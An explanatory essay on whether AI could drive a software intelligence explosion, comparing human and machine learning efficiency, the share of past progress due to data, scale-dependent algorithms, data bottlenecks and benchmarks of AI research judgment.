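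They then imagine an AI system that could replace every researcher at an AI company, is trained with 10²⁸ FLOP and, once trained, gets as much done per calculation as a human expert. Its training would have taken 10,000 times as much calculation as the expert's learning, a gap of four orders of magnitude. Both amounts are uncertain, so Davidson and Houlden put the gap at between two and six orders.

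People aren't perfect learners either, so there is room above the human level. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways to improve on human learning:

| Improvement | Type | Gain in efficiency | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use more data for a learner of the brain's size | Data | 10–100,000 times | 1–5 |
| Spend more of the time on relevant material | Data | 3–10 times | 0.5–1 |
| Use better material | Data | 3–300 times | 0.5–2.5 |
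| Remove the brain's physical limits | Algorithm | 3–100 times | 0.5–2 |
| Extend the differences that make some people cleverer than others | Algorithm | 3–10 times | 0.5–1 |
| Design a better learning procedure than evolution did | Algorithm | 3–30 times | 0.5–1.5 |
| Let AI copies share their internal states instead of using language | Coordination | 3–10 times | 0.5–1 |

The brain's physical limits include slow signals between distant regions and connections that can adjust only to nearby activity. A training program can adjust every setting in a network according to the final error.

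Data improvements contribute 2 to 8.5 orders of magnitude, algorithm improvements 1.5 to 4.5, and coordination 0.5 to 1, for a total of 4 to 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected that some of the gains overlap, so they lowered the top of the range to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders needed to reach human efficiency puts the ceiling 6 to 16 orders above their hypothetical AI researcher.

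At least half of the room for improvement above the human level in this list comes from data. So a machine with an algorithm as good as the brain's might still gain more from better data than from a better algorithm. But every range in the table is a guess, and the largest depends on a questionable argument about the brain's size.

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) had earlier put the ceiling about 13 orders of magnitude above a future model trained with 10²⁹ FLOP. They thought better chip technology could add about two orders with current methods and six near the physical limits, so they saw much more room for improvement in software. Their estimate only weakly supports the later figure, because Davidson worked on both and used the same method.

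Davidson and Houlden translate their range into 6 to 16 years of progress. They do this using effective compute, the amount of calculation in training multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software, which they estimate has recently grown about tenfold a year. In *GATE*, Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) point out that this measure puts different kinds of progress on one scale. Better software may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than it creates new ones.

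Davidson and Houlden acknowledge the objection that the gains they imagine are much larger than any on record. In the best-documented case, the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell a hundredfold over three years. But that figure measures how much less computation an existing ability needs, while the ceiling on software improvement concerns how much more a fixed amount of computation could do. There may be less room for the first kind of gain, since no software could give a pocket calculator the abilities of an expert.

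The height of the ceiling also matters less than it might seem. In their simulation of an explosion, Davidson and Houlden estimate how many times software doubles when total research effort doubles. They count an improvement as one doubling if it is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. If software doubles more than once, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Their median guess is 1.2 doublings at the start, falling steadily to zero at the ceiling, so it drops below 1 and doublings start to slow down a sixth of the way there.

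They estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years. In response to a reader's comment, Davidson later raised the top of the range from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude above the human level. This barely changed the chance of more than three years' progress but raised the chance of more than ten by roughly ten percentage points.

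### Is the brain undertrained?

The largest gain in the table relies on the Chinchilla scaling law, under which a model should be trained on about 20 tokens of data per parameter. Davidson and Houlden treat each of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ connections as a parameter and each second of 30 years as one data point, which makes about 10⁹ data points. The brain has one data point for every 100,000 connections, two million times below the scaling law's ratio. A smaller learner with more data should be able to do as well as the brain with much less computation.

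We can estimate how much less compute is needed using the Chinchilla formula and DeepMind's published constants. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so a brain of this size would use about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives the same error for a model with about 250 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens, which would use about 10¹⁹ FLOP. The reduction is between four and five orders of magnitude, close to the 4.5 that Tamay Besiroglu calculated for Forethought.

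But the result is hard to believe, because the largest version of GPT-2 had six times as many parameters, trained on a similar amount of text, and couldn't do most of what an adult can. The formula describes how one kind of network learns to predict text, and it evidently doesn't describe the brain. Davidson and Houlden accept that the brain may follow a completely different law, so their range starts at a factor of only ten.

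The answer also depends on what we count as a data point. At the rate physiologists measured, a person's eyes send the brain about 2.4 million bytes a second, or 1.5 × 10¹⁵ bytes over 30 years of 16-hour days. That is 15 bytes per connection. The recommended 20 tokens come to about 40 bytes, so on this count the brain gets more than a third of the recommended amount. Much of this data is repetitive, so the true shortage is probably between the two figures.

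The brain's size may also explain how people learn from so little data, as Gwern suggests. In the calculation above, the smaller model needs eight times as much data as the brain. Shrinking the learner therefore improves compute efficiency but worsens sample efficiency.

### Little data, many calculations

Dividing 10²⁴ FLOP by 10⁹ seconds gives 10¹⁵ FLOP for each second of experience. A child in a talkative home hears a little more than one word every two waking seconds, so the brain does about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for each word the child hears. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, so training it took about 10¹² FLOP per token. By this estimate, the brain does more than a thousand times as much computation per word as GPT-3's training did per token, though the brain uses some of this for seeing and moving.

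OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, using about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is a third of the estimated computation in a human lifetime, although GPT-3 read hundreds of times as many words as a heavy reader does by the age of twenty. A learner can therefore need very little data and still do a great deal of computation. GPT-3's lower total doesn't make it the better learner, since an adult can do much more.

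The data gap is measured in words, while Davidson and Houlden's similar-looking gap of two to six orders of magnitude is measured in calculations. Of the two, only calculations limit what a company can do with a fixed set of chips. Suppose engineers found an algorithm that needed only 10⁹ data points to become an expert but did 10¹⁹ FLOP on each. Training would take 10²⁸ FLOP, the same as for Davidson and Houlden's hypothetical AI researcher. The algorithm would be as sample-efficient as a person but wouldn't reduce the computation needed for training. It would still be useful for learning skills for which little data exists.

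### Copied data, live interaction or a better learner

How much human learning should raise our estimate of the limit on AI software progress therefore depends on why people need so little data. In the next table's made-up example, present methods need 10 trillion tokens to teach a model some skill, and engineers cut this a thousandfold, to 10 billion.

| Why people need less data | What the machine has to do | Total calculation, in tokens' worth of training | Gain at fixed hardware |
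|---|---|---|---|
| Their data is better, and engineers can copy it | Train on 10 billion better tokens | 10 billion | 1,000 times |
| They interact with people and things | Have 10 billion exchanges, each costing as much as 100 tokens of training | 1 trillion | 10 times |
| They have a better algorithm that does the same work per token | Train on 10 billion tokens | 10 billion | 1,000 times |
| They have a better algorithm that does 1,000 times the work per token | Train on 10 billion tokens | 10 trillion | None |

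If the human advantage lies in data that engineers can copy, they need to make or record it only once to train any number of models. This would allow fast progress on existing chips until better data no longer helped the learner. Results from models suggest this gain is limited, since transcripts of speech to children were worth at most about ten times as much as ordinary text. Other data could be worth more, because nobody has recorded everything a child perceives.

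If people learn from less data because they interact, every new model needs its own interactions, because feedback helps most when it addresses the learner's own mistakes. Each interaction takes computing power to run the learner and perhaps also a teacher or a simulated world. In the BabyLM Challenge, feedback from a larger model reduced the amount of text needed but took more computing time than training on the text it replaced.

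Interaction also takes time. Ten billion exchanges of one second each would take 317 years one after another, or 12 days if 10,000 copies of the model shared them. But copies working at the same time can't use each other's latest answers. The learner that located a cup's cut-off with ten questions, each depending on the last answer, would need about 1,000 if it had to ask them all at once.

The time needed to learn through interaction therefore varies with the skill. A program can test millions of answers to mathematical problems in an hour, but a medical trial has to wait for patients to recover. If people's advantage comes mainly from interaction, the limit on how far AI software can improve could be high for mathematics and programming and much lower for work that depends on slow events outside the computer.

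If people need fewer examples simply because they have a better learning algorithm, engineers would have to discover it only once, and it should help with most skills. Of the possible explanations, this one would leave AI software the most room to improve, provided the algorithm didn't need much more computation per example on a chip. The estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for the brain is too uncertain to tell whether it would.

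### How much past progress came from data?

Engineers have been improving both data and algorithms for years, so past progress might indicate which has more room for improvement. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the evidence in 2026, and its best guess is that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. Researchers have usually called this algorithmic progress, but Epoch AI thinks much of it may have come from better data.

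Epoch AI draws on the AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument that developers used to train on lightly filtered web pages, and now use heavily processed and often artificial text that targets the tasks they care about. His example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that gets far better results than Meta's earlier Llama 2 with nearly the same design. AI companies also spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments and worked examples from experts.

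Some of these gains come from larger models. DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training computation. That 3% excludes BERT's own training, just as the BabyLM word limit excludes the teacher model's training text. Copying a better model reduces the computation needed for an existing ability, but it doesn't show developers how to go beyond the best model they have, so it does little to raise the limit on what AI software can do.

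In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author published an experiment that separated the gains from newer training data and newer model recipes. For each of several years between 2019 and 2025, they took the published recipe for a leading open model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on different combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. Newer data cut the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Measured in orders of magnitude, data provided about two-thirds of the total gain.

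Multiplying the two factors gives a 44-fold gain, but using the newest recipe and the newest data together gave only about a 15-fold gain. The experiment may also overstate the value of data for today's models. A small model has little capacity to spare for bad text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. The researchers also note that many changes to model design were meant to keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that a test on small models can't measure.

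### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, each with one modern component replaced by an older version. Together, the changes they tested made less than a tenfold difference. Adding published estimates for changes they didn't test, including better data, brought the total gain to less than a hundredfold.

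They then compared the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the older LSTM at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a fairly high level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with the size of the training run. Extending the trend to about 10²² FLOP, roughly what developers used for a notable model in 2023, gives early Transformers a 352-fold advantage over LSTMs.

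Developers gained another factor of 3.7 by adopting the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Multiplying by 2.6 for everything else gives a total of about 3,360, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of it, measured in orders of magnitude. But the total relies on extending the trend about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM runs, so a small error in the slope would change it a lot.

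Gundlach and colleagues left better data out of that total. They estimated from other studies that it contributed a factor of three at most, compared with 12 in Patel's experiment. Most of the disagreement about data's share comes from the different periods studied. Patel's experiment started with the recipe for GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it missed the switch to Transformers that provided most of Gundlach and colleagues' total. Patel's experiment also included newer data collections, which Gundlach and colleagues agree could have a larger effect.

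Gains that depend on scale affect how far AI software can improve because a software intelligence explosion would have to happen with hardware held fixed. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the algorithms they studied improved efficiency about 20-fold for training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with 3,360-fold at the scale of 2023. Using figures from an earlier version of the study, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculated that progress would have been about half as fast at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP.

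If future progress were also half as fast, Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 doublings of software per doubling of effort would fall to 0.6, and progress would slow from the start. But they already lowered an earlier figure from 3 to 1.7 to allow for fixed hardware, so halving their median would partly count the same effect twice.

The same dependence on scale could also favour an explosion. Some algorithms look useless on small computers but work on large ones, so a company that began an explosion with far more chips than companies have today might find many improvements that nobody could have noticed before. These could include the algorithms that make people efficient, if those work well only in a network the size of a brain. Researchers with too few chips to train such a network could not tell that they had found the right algorithm.

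Epoch AI concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than it had thought, but still possible. Software is improving faster than older forecasts assumed, which makes an explosion more likely, but the need for larger training runs works against it. That need may matter less where progress comes from better data, since a company could perhaps improve its practice environments without bigger training runs.

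### Will AI run out of good examples?

If better data has driven much of the progress so far, progress might slow once AI has learned what it can from people. In a later article on data bottlenecks, Forethought argues that this would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it. Software progress means reaching the same capability with less computation and less data, so an explosion wouldn't need ever more text, but data quality is a harder problem.

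Companies now improve their data by collecting demonstrations of skills that people already have, for example by paying former investment bankers to build financial models. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to create better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time. This uses scarce computing power, but it is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

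Forethought argues that this would make every later step harder by about the same proportion. If it would otherwise take four months to get from human-level AI to something somewhat better, and one more month to reach superintelligence, the two steps might instead take six months and six weeks, so progress would still speed up.

The conclusion depends on the extra difficulty staying roughly constant. If it made the first step take 1.5 times as long and the second 6 times as long, both would take six months and progress wouldn't speed up. The difficulty could grow like this if each generation of AI had to learn from examples further beyond anything people had checked.

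Forethought also describes a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI system invented a replacement, its own description would at first be the only material about it. A human researcher can learn a new method from one paper and a few attempts, but current models need far more examples. AI could therefore match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind them on methods it had just invented.

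Sample efficiency therefore matters to an explosion even if chips are the main limit. One reader objected that an explosion might be difficult or impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do, because researchers need to keep developing good judgment as their field changes, and each new development offers only a few examples to learn from. Forethought replied that AI could reach parity with people before then by using its advantages in speed and numbers. It expects AI companies to compensate for lower sample efficiency by writing large numbers of artificial examples or by improving how models learn, and it would be surprised if data problems made an explosion take more than twice as long.

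Forethought describes several ways AI could reach human sample efficiency, including better training algorithms and better learning from material that models read while working. It acknowledges that nobody knows how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved so far. Its strongest point is that a learning algorithm can work in areas it wasn't designed for. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game. Similarly, people learned string theory with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

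This would still leave AI short of experience in most jobs. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each occupation could record their screens and wear head cameras, which would produce more than 300 years of experience per occupation in four months. Results from models trained on recordings of children suggest that these recordings would help less than their length implies, since a model can't ask the worker questions. Companies may also refuse to share recordings that contain their trade secrets.

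### AI that chooses its own experiments

AI research is one field where machines can already get their own experience, because the experiments run on computers. A system that designs its own experiments is an active learner, and it needs fewer experiments if it chooses them well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments on eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training text for a language model.

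The model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second, fixed model wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one graphics processor for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked under the same limits with the same coding model. They compared each AI model with the best expert attempt on each task and calculated:

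compute multiplier = processor time the expert needed to reach a score ÷ processor time the model needed to reach it

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, needed about 17 hours of experiments to match what the best expert did with 40, a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282, versus $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that.

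With hardware fixed, a multiplier of 2.3 has the same effect on a sequence of experiments as a processor 2.3 times as fast. This would help a company approach the software ceiling sooner, but it wouldn't raise the ceiling. The result shows that Opus 5.5 uses experiments efficiently, but it doesn't show that the model learned this skill efficiently, because it trained on far more text than any researcher has read.

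The quality of the models' final results improved more slowly than their speed, doubling every 14.6 months relative to the experts with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also had another AI model classify 540 of the AI-designed solutions by originality. Most of them adjusted or combined published methods. None contained a newly invented component, but neither did the experts' solutions, so a 40-hour limit may leave little room for invention.

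Models also made mistakes that good experimenters avoid. The best human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether its result was due to chance. A learner that mistakes chance results for real improvements will choose its next experiments badly.

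Each task also came with a score to improve, which gave the models clear and quick feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The test also left out the much larger experiments that leading AI companies run, many at a time, and the work of deciding which problems are worth studying.

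When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a published forecasting model, the forecast probability that better research judgment alone would make AI progress keep speeding up rose from 51% to 88%. This assumes that judgment improves as fast in large-scale research as on the eight tasks, and that models get better at choosing problems as quickly as at designing experiments.

Two other tests suggest that models are weaker at choosing problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other on an estimated 77%. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad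 directions but were far behind on specific approaches.

Both tests reward agreement with human researchers, so a model with better judgment than theirs would also lose points. *TasteVal* avoids this problem by scoring the experiment's actual results, but it can do so only for problems people have already chosen.
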